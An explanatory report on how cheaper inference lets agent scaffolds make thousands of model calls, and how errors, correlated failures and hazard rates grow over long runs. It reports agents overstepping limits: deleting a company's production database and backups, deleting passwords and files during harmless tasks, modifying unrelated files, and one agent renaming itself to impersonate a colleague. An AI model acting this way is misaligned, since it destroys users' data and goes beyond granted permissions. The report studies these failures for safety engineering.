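# How cheap inference affects the safety of AI agent scaffolds that make many model calls

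## What an agentic scaffold is and how it spends model calls

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a command or keep a record of its earlier output. Engineers therefore wrap it in software that sends it a request, carries out the action named in the reply, and includes the result in the next request. That software is an agentic scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make an AI agent. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and companies use them for research, customer service and office work. Because the price of a request has fallen steeply, builders can now allow an agent thousands of requests on a task that once got a few dozen. Whether the extra requests make the agent safer or more dangerous depends a good deal on how the scaffold uses them.

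### Calls, tools and the loop

A model call is one request to a language model and the response it returns. Providers count both in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A tool is a function that the scaffold makes available to the model, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The model requests a tool by naming it and its inputs in a response. Only the scaffold can run the tool, so it can also block the request.

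Many writers call the scaffold a harness. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool list that engineers prepare in advance, and "harness" for the software that then runs the agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects this distinction on the grounds that the running software keeps rebuilding the prepared part. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition than most, with four requirements: a loop, without which the system answers once and stops; tools; some management of the text that goes into each call; and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions, such as a step limit or an automatic test. Without such a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what its final message claims.

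In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the scaffold runs a simple loop. It assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the response requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the loop. If the response is a final answer, the loop ends. When the conversation grows past a set size, the scaffold condenses it before calling the model, and later calls lose whatever the summary leaves out. A step is one turn of the loop, consisting of one action by the model and its execution. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its record is a trajectory. Builders often cap the length of a run. For example, the experiments in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allowed 250 steps and two hours per task.

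Since the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, the scaffold has to resend the history every time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight models as they repaired real software faults and found that this rereading drove the cost more than the text the models wrote. The amount of rereading grows faster than the number of calls. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, a run of 20 calls reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens. A run of 75 calls reads 2.85 million, more than thirteen times as many tokens for less than four times the calls. Providers can store the repeated part and charge less for it, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that the model still processes just as many tokens. Resending the history matters for safety because a late call works from a long record that earlier calls produced, including their mistakes.

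### One repair with 20 calls, and with 2,000

A programmer at an online shop might ask an agent to fix software that sometimes charges a customer twice, giving it the complaint, the code and permission to run commands. With 20 calls, the agent might use four to search the code for the payment routine, five to read the files it finds, three to reproduce the double charge, three to edit the code, four to run the tests and fix anything the edit broke, and the last one to report back.

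Twenty calls is on the low side for a real repair. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 31 tool calls per task, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder about 50, on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 faults from public software projects.

If the agent has 2,000 calls and the model stays the same, the scaffold has six main uses for those calls. The table gives an invented example of how to divide them. In it, an orchestrator is a model instance that divides up a task, sub-agents are the instances that do the parts, and a monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones.

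| Use of calls | In the double-charge repair | Calls | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | One run of 75 steps, long enough to read the whole payment system | 75 | In sequence |
| Parallel attempts | Seven more runs of 75 steps, each on its own copy of the code | 525 | In parallel |
| Retries | Two of the eight runs fail the tests, and the scaffold starts them afresh | 150 | In sequence |
| Self-critique | In each of the ten runs, ten calls review and revise the repair | 100 | In sequence |
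| Delegation | Before the attempts begin, an orchestrator and four sub-agents study logs and past changes, 30 calls each | 150 | Both |
| Monitoring | A monitor checks each of the 1,000 calls above | 1,000 | Alongside |

Once the scaffold has several finished repairs, it needs a verifier to pick one. A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is acceptable. Here it is the shop's tests, but elsewhere it may be a second model or a person.

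Some projects already work on this scale. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* is a commercial product in which an orchestrator directs up to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls on one task. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, each made up of many calls, and the scaffold started a new session whenever one ended. Some agents worked on the compiler in parallel while others had special jobs, such as criticising the design. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because agents solve the wrong problem if the tests that check their work are flawed.

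Risk builds up differently when calls run in sequence than when they run in parallel. If step 6 of a run misreads a log, step 7 starts from that misreading, and the repair will be right only if a later step corrects the error. Retries and self-critique also run in sequence, but a fresh retry discards the earlier conversation, while a critique call reads the text it is meant to check.

Parallel attempts run without access to one another's work. This makes a successful repair more likely, because one good repair among eight is enough if the tests can identify it. It also makes harm more likely, because if any one of the eight runs deletes the customer records, choosing a different run's repair does not restore them. Giving each run a separate copy of the code protects the code, but not a live database that all eight runs can reach.

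Delegation combines parallel and sequential calls, since the sub-agents work at the same time and every later call builds on their reports. A monitor can check each action before the scaffold executes it, which slows every step, or read the record afterwards, when it can only report damage that has already happened.

The builder doesn't always choose the number of calls. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, because repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. Bai and colleagues ran each repair four times and found that success stopped improving beyond runs of middling cost, while the most expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. So where long runs fail more often than short ones, the extra length may be a result of the agent's difficulties rather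 than their cause.

### Failure, harm and misuse

Three things can go wrong with the shop's repair. The agent may not fix the double charge. It may do damage while fixing it, by deleting data or going beyond its permissions. Or someone may use the agent to do harm on purpose.

In a well-known case of damage during ordinary work, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, on 24 April 2026. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

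Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured this kind of damage on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project notes and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the passwords. Over about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs under three permissive scaffolds, and in 0.2% to 4.5% under a scaffold that asks before continuing. Every scenario contained a trap for a careless agent, so ordinary work would probably give lower rates. Still, the rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the scaffold.

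When someone misuses an agent, completing the task causes the harm. If a thief tells an agent to find the double-charge fault and exploit it, extra calls that make the agent more dependable help the thief as much as they would help the shop. Much safety testing of models has looked at whether they comply with harmful requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such compliance from the consequences of failing at legitimate work.

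An unreliable agent isn't necessarily unsafe. If the shop's agent gives up on half its repairs, leaves the code unchanged and tells the programmer so, it is a poor tool but one the programmer can tolerate. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by setting separate standards for completing the task, completing it using only authorised actions, and ending safely. An agent can end safely by stopping or handing over to a person. The standards can conflict, because stopping protects the database but leaves the double charge in place.

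An agent can also be reliable without being safe. An agent that repairs the fault every time, but also copies customers' card numbers into a public log each time, is perfectly reliable and would pass the shop's tests. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, and checks of the end result did not detect such oversteps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole trajectory, not only the outcome.

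Counting oversteps is not enough, because they differ so much in weight. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a grave one in 1% of tasks, and few shops would think the two equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason: an average hides rare disasters.

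Calls also differ in what they can affect. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Similarly, in the 2,000-call repair, the monitor's 1,000 calls and the critique calls that only comment on the code cannot delete a database. The exposure to direct damage therefore depends on how many calls can act on something that matters.

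### Errors that come singly and errors that come together

Two errors are independent when one is equally likely whether or not the other happens, and correlated when they tend to happen together. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of bad repairs and a second misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of bad repairs get past both. If the second reviewer misses only repairs that the first also misses, 5% do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use these rates in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to show how much the value of a second review can vary, in this case tenfold, without any change in either reviewer's accuracy.

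Calls inside one scaffold can make the same mistake for many reasons. They usually go to the same model and start from the same complaint. In the 2,000-call repair, every attempt also begins from the reports of the same four sub-agents. If the sub-agent that read the logs identifies the wrong routine as the cause, eight attempts may repair that routine, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Carlini had a similar problem when the 16 agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the 16 agents were no more useful than one.

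Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of mixing them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Item difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, even though people also disagreed about many of the items. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more similar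 errors.

Correlation weakens voting, retries and second opinions, which rely on one call getting right what another got wrong. But if each run has the same small chance of doing something disastrous, at least one of the eight is less likely to do so when the runs are correlated than when they are independent, because correlated runs tend to go wrong together or not at all. A scaffold that makes its calls more varied may therefore catch more mistakes but also be more likely to have at least one disastrous run.

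If the shop keeps the same model, tools and permissions and raises only its call budget, from 20 to 2,000, how does the risk change?

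## How falling prices lead to more calls per task

Somebody has to pay for the shop's 2,000 calls. The bill follows from an accounting identity:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per call × number of calls.

If the budget and the length of a call stay the same, the number of calls the budget buys is inversely proportional to the price. At a thirteenth of the old price, the money that bought 20 calls buys 260. One prominent estimate is that prices fall roughly 13-fold in a single year. After a second such year the same money buys 3,380 calls, so the shop could reach 2,000 in under two years without spending more.

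In practice, calls get longer as a run goes on because each one resends the history. In the earlier example, a 20-call run read 210,000 tokens. Thirteen times that is 2.73 million tokens, enough for thirteen separate 20-call runs (260 calls) but only about 73 calls in a single run. A price fall therefore pays for more calls if the builder makes fresh attempts or short checks instead of extending one long run, although providers' discounts on repeated text narrow the difference.

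### When total spending rises

Builders may also change the budget. Economists measure how buyers respond to a price by its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If Q is the number of tokens that buyers want at price p, the elasticity is ε = −(p/Q)(dQ/dp). Total spending is pQ, and differentiating it gives

d(pQ)/dp = Q(1 − ε).

Spending rises after a price fall if and only if elasticity is above one. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, a 13-fold price fall raises token use 3.6-fold and cuts spending by 72%. With an elasticity of 1.5, token use rises 47-fold and spending rises 3.6-fold.

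*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that the price elasticity of demand for AI inference will be above one because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. Total spending would then rise as prices fall. This is the Jevons effect, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. But new applications add tasks, so demand for tokens can be elastic even if each task still takes, say, 20 calls. Calls per task can also rise while total spending falls.

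### How fast the price is falling

Estimates of the price fall differ mostly in what they hold constant. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarised work by the research group Epoch AI that fixed a score on a benchmark (a standard test) and looked for the cheapest way to reach it at each date. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also fixed the score, but over an earlier and shorter period. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the list price per token at a given level of capability, across all models on sale. Commercial indexes, which Phillips (2026) described in *The AI boom has a new complication*, track the average price buyers pay per token, whichever models they choose.

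| Source | Period | Held constant | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | About three years to 2026 | Benchmark score | 13-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to late 2025 | Benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold a year |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Model capability, per token | About 40% a year (1.7-fold) |
| Silicon Data index, in Phillips | Late May to October 2026 | Nothing | 54% in about five months |
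| Ramp index, in Phillips | Late February to autumn 2026 | Supplier only (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 48% from its peak |

The 13-fold figure is an average over mathematics, science and games. In one of the steeper cases, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. None of these figures measures agents at work. Gundlach and colleagues did include SWE-bench Verified, the standard set of software repairs, but had only 21 prices from 19 models. Their average rate for repairs looks similar to the others, but the data are also compatible with no fall at all.

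The yearly price falls of 13-fold and 1.7-fold measure different things. The 13-fold estimate is for the price of reaching a fixed score, which falls when a buyer switches to whichever model is now cheapest, and falls further if that model needs fewer tokens. The 1.7-fold estimate comes from Zhu's index, which covers expensive models as well as cheap ones and leaves out token use. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59% a year. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but could not tell from the data whether the price had fallen or risen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest routes, so they could not be used to test the 13-fold estimate either.

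Zhu found that list prices of models already on the market fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The whole quality-adjusted price decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. The price at constant quality fell 71% a year, while the prices of existing models fell 14% a year, or rose 11% if heavily used models count for more. A shop that keeps the same model therefore can't expect falling prices to pay for many extra calls. It has to move to a newer model that does equally good work for less.

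The commercial indexes fell partly because companies switched to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that more agent use also lowers the average price of a token, because much of the text in agents' long runs is repeated and therefore discounted. So low prices and many calls go together partly because the calls themselves lower the average price.

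### How many tokens agents use

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. In their study of software repairs, Bai and colleagues found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one reply. These ratios show how much a builder adds to the bill by replacing a chatbot with an agent, but not how a price cut changes the length of one job, because they compare different kinds of work.

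The cost of even a single repair is hard to predict. Two runs by the same agent on the same repair could differ up to 30-fold in tokens, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy did not improve beyond a moderate level of spending. Experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use, and the models underestimated their own use when asked beforehand. All eight models tended to use more tokens on the repairs that every one of them failed, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used around 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop, which can also let a loop of retries run out of control.

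Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, held the price fixed and varied the instructions instead. The experiment ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 2,700 times on five repairs, with twelve descriptions of each repair, three settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, and fifteen repeats of every combination. Cutting a full specification to a short account of what the user needs raised spending by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%, and on one repair spending more than doubled. The reasoning setting had a larger effect, with average spending rising from about 12 cents a run at the lowest setting to 56 cents at the highest. The agents already solved four of the five repairs at least 98% of the time, so extra spending could achieve almost no improvement on those four.

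In Smékal's successful runs, cost also rose closely with the number of turns (a correlation of 0.95 on logarithmic scales). Text written by the model made up only 2.7% of tokens but 51% of cost, because the provider had stored 96% of the input and charged little for rereading it. Such discounts reduce the effect of the quadratic growth in rereading on the builder's budget and make long runs easier to afford. The runs covered only five repairs and one model, but spending differed nearly fivefold at the same price, a difference large enough to show that price is only one of several things that set an agent's budget.

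An extreme case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. If each agent made one call a minute, they would have made about 53 million calls in total. The case is weak evidence of how ordinary buyers respond to price, since OpenAI develops its own models and doesn't buy them at list price. But it does show how many calls a developer will make for a single task if the result is valuable enough and the model is good enough to find it.

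### Expensive models, and models that need fewer calls

Builders who always want the best model may not see their costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. People who test agents for safety face the same costs. The choice of model also greatly affects how many agents the world's hardware can support. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones, though it is unknown whether anyone will want that many.

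Better models can also do the same job in fewer calls. On the same repairs, Kimi-K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than OpenAI's GPT-5, which opened and edited fewer files and repeated itself less. Such improvements reduce the number of calls per task even as falling prices make more calls affordable.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference will remain a heavy expense. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts. Ord thinks this training helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so buyers get the benefit only if they pay for those outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each task adds its own inference cost.

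Ord adds that reinforcement learning is a weak substitute for inference. In charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so getting the full gain from training would take two such increases, or 10,000 times the computing power.

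Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including the point that harder tasks often need more steps. It mainly objects that Ord compared models that were each the best available at the time. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points read from charts with no numbers on one axis. Newer training methods have produced curves more than twice as steep, though at a much smaller scale.

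An example from Epoch AI shows that the cost of a task can fall even when the price per token rises. To answer about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A builder with a fixed budget could afford three times as many attempts at this level of accuracy, but they would use fewer tokens in total.

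Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different buyers. Those who move to each new frontier model keep paying for long outputs, and the flat or rising cost of running benchmarks supports Ord on that point. Those content with last year's performance get the savings. Epoch AI concedes that the savings may slow, since very small models may never make good agents. It also concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models that developers train to imitate larger ones. If so, a builder who buys thousands of cheap calls because of a test score may get worse work than the score suggested.

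### Price or capability as the cause

Token use has grown much faster than falling prices alone can explain. In Zhang and colleagues' data, weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. The average price paid fell 17% a year, or about 40% over the whole period. The price elasticity of demand would have to be about 19 for price alone to account for the growth. Much of it must have come from new customers, new kinds of work and better models.

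Buyers also seem to care more about capability than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that being one standard deviation more capable goes with a market share roughly 15 times as large, while halving the price goes with a share about 1.6 times as large. They warn that the price estimate may be too low, because expensive models may have strengths that their capability measure misses. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found demand inelastic overall, though some of the cheapest models were used very heavily. Both results come largely from comparing different models, so they are weak evidence of what one builder does when prices fall.

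More recent business figures point to a stronger response. According to Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, businesses' token use kept rising in August and September 2026 while their spending on tokens stayed flat. If only price had changed, that would mean an elasticity of about one. But new models also came out and companies switched suppliers during those months, and the figures don't separate more calls per task from more tasks.

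The closest evidence on individual tasks also comes from Zhang and colleagues. Coding agents' tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, which suggests longer runs, larger files or both. They could not determine from their data whether lower prices raise or reduce token use, but more capable models clearly went with higher use. This makes capability the better-supported cause of longer runs, though price must set some limit. If the price of software repairs also fell 13-fold a year, one of Smékal's 56-cent runs would have cost about $95 two years earlier, and few builders would have paid for eight of them to keep one.

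A cleaner test would track how the length of agents' runs changes when the price of the same model changes. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 Pro model by about three quarters in June 2026 and reversed most of the cut at the end of August. Usually, though, cheaper calls come with a new model, as Zhu's index shows, so price and capability change together. A shop that reaches 2,000 calls by switching to a new model has also changed how likely each call is to go wrong.

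## How errors accumulate over a long run

Small differences in how often a single call goes wrong become large ones over a long run. In the simplest model, a task has N necessary steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then

chance of success = p^N.

An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 20 such steps in 82% of runs, and its success rate drops below one half at 69 steps. If all 75 steps of the shop's longer run were necessary, the agent would succeed 47% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability s:

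N = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can handle tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that single-question tests understate progress, because a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on them.

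N is the number of steps the task needs, which is usually smaller than the number of calls. If 2,000 calls all had to be right, an agent with p = 0.99 would succeed about twice in a billion tries. But no run in the shop's 2,000-call repair is longer than 75 steps, and many of the calls are spare attempts or checks. A bigger budget raises N only if the builder uses it for longer tasks. Even on the same task, a bigger budget can lower the success rate if an unnecessary step spoils finished work.

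### Hazard, recovery and dependence

Real agents don't have the same error rate at every step. The hazard rate h at a step is the chance that the run fails there, given that it has not failed so far. The chance of getting through N steps is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N) ≈ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)),

where the approximation holds if each h is small. With a constant hazard this reduces to the first formula. If the hazard falls during a run, an agent that has got through the first hundred steps is a safer bet for the next hundred. If it rises, the last steps of a long run are the ones to worry about.

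An agent that repairs some of its errors has a hazard rate lower than its error rate. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors before they matter. Its hazard rate is then 0.1% per step, and its chance of success falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs, which averaged 7.6 errors each, only one of which was critical to the failure. Agents later repaired 62% of the other 331 errors, while 31% persisted to the end and the rest had no effect. These figures come only from failed runs, so they probably understate how often agents recover.

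For a given error rate per step, a run is more likely to be free of errors if errors tend to occur together. Suppose each of 75 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs. If the errors are independent, 47% of runs have no errors. If they always occur together, 99% of runs have no errors and the other 1% go wrong at every step. If no run contains more than one error, only 25% have none. However, errors that occur together also make voting between calls less effective.

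### The half-life debate

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results: a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The time horizon T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

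S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

In Ord's half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The agent should manage 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data in early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. The half-life model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. The fit suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from early mistakes.

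Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting themselves, but noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same result. A footnote added that pooling easy and hard tasks could also have this effect on the agents' curves.

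In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve, which is common in medicine and engineering:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the timescale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below one and rises if k is above one. The estimated k was below one for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and was 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall but no clear change in shape. Hamilton found the values below one reassuring because they suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. However, the longer tasks in METR's collection are also harder, so the data hardly distinguish the effect of length from that of difficulty.

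This result changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. The choice between a constant and a declining hazard matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than an agent's 50% time horizon. If that horizon is ten hours, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of up to about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies it only up to about 31 seconds. On 40-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies 6% success and the Weibull curve implies 20%.

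METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time, is 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain. This is a problem for safety because a shop is unlikely to give an agent access to its payment system if the agent succeeds only 50% of the time.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a single curve

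In November 2026, Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show a falling hazard within tasks. The reason, as in Ord's footnote, is that METR's curve compares different tasks, which vary in difficulty as well as length.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent's hazard is constant within each group, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. The last column below shows the prediction from the one-hour result, assuming a single constant hazard for all tasks.

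| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Prediction from one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The success rate across all tasks falls much more slowly than predicted. The hazard does not drop on any individual task, but it appears to drop from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth when all tasks are combined. By eight hours the agent has almost no successes left on hard tasks, so the combined rate mainly reflects the easy ones.

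Enough variation in difficulty can even hide a rising hazard. Zhao gives each task a difficulty multiplier Z, so that the agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a fixed timescale. The shape k is the same for every task, and the plotted curve is the average over all values of Z. Suppose that curve has the form METR uses,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where T is the time horizon and β the steepness. For any k equal to or greater than β, some distribution of difficulty reproduces the curve exactly. For a smaller k, none does. Mixing tasks can make a hazard look as if it falls faster than it does, but never the reverse, so the curve sets a minimum for k and no maximum.

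If β is below one, the hazard within tasks may be falling, constant or rising. The direction is certain only if β is above one, in which case the hazard is rising. Hamilton's values of 0.6 to 0.9 are also only minimums. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a β of 0.53.

Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. Two runs of the same task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the probability that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Requiring two successes is therefore like doubling the task's length if the hazard is constant (k = 1), but like lengthening it by only 41% if k = 2.

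On this basis, the hazard appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for nine of ten models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed. No version of the analysis showed a falling hazard.

### The same steps in a longer task

METR records only whether the agent completed the task, so even repeated runs don't show when it failed. Interpreting the results as a hazard within tasks requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If success falls as tasks get longer, a single survival curve can always fit the results, whatever happened in the early stages, so results recorded only at the end usually cannot show that the assumption is false.

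Zhao therefore tested it on a task with checkable steps, in four experiments with analysis plans fixed in advance. Each problem was a chain of small sums, in which the model multiplied the previous result by one given value and added another. The short version of each problem was the first half of the long version. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length. Zhao then compared how often the model got every step of the shared first half right in the short and long versions.

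| Experiment | Model | Steps, short and long | Drop in success on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Replication, two settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In every experiment, the models did worse on identical steps when more steps followed. In the pilot, 697 of 800 short runs got the first 24 steps right, compared with 573 of 800 long runs. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, and for about half on gpt-oss-20b. For at least some problems, errors also built up faster in the second half of a long run than in the first, which is direct evidence of a rising hazard.

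When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway result and set the second half as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about what it was on a short task. A scaffold could do the same by starting a fresh conversation partway through, but only if it could verify the halfway result.

These results come from two small open models doing arithmetic without tools, and agents on long tasks may behave differently. But one counterexample is enough to show that the prefix assumption can fail. A builder who wants to know whether step 70 is riskier than step 7 has to record whether the work is still correct at fixed points during the run.

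### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied what happens after a model makes a mistake. They gave each model a list pairing common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

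Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when the history had no errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were affected no less than smaller ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

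The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such models are now standard in agents, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem than it was in 2025. But Zhao's two models also reasoned before answering and still did worse in longer tasks, so reasoning seems to protect against one cause of rising error rates but not others.

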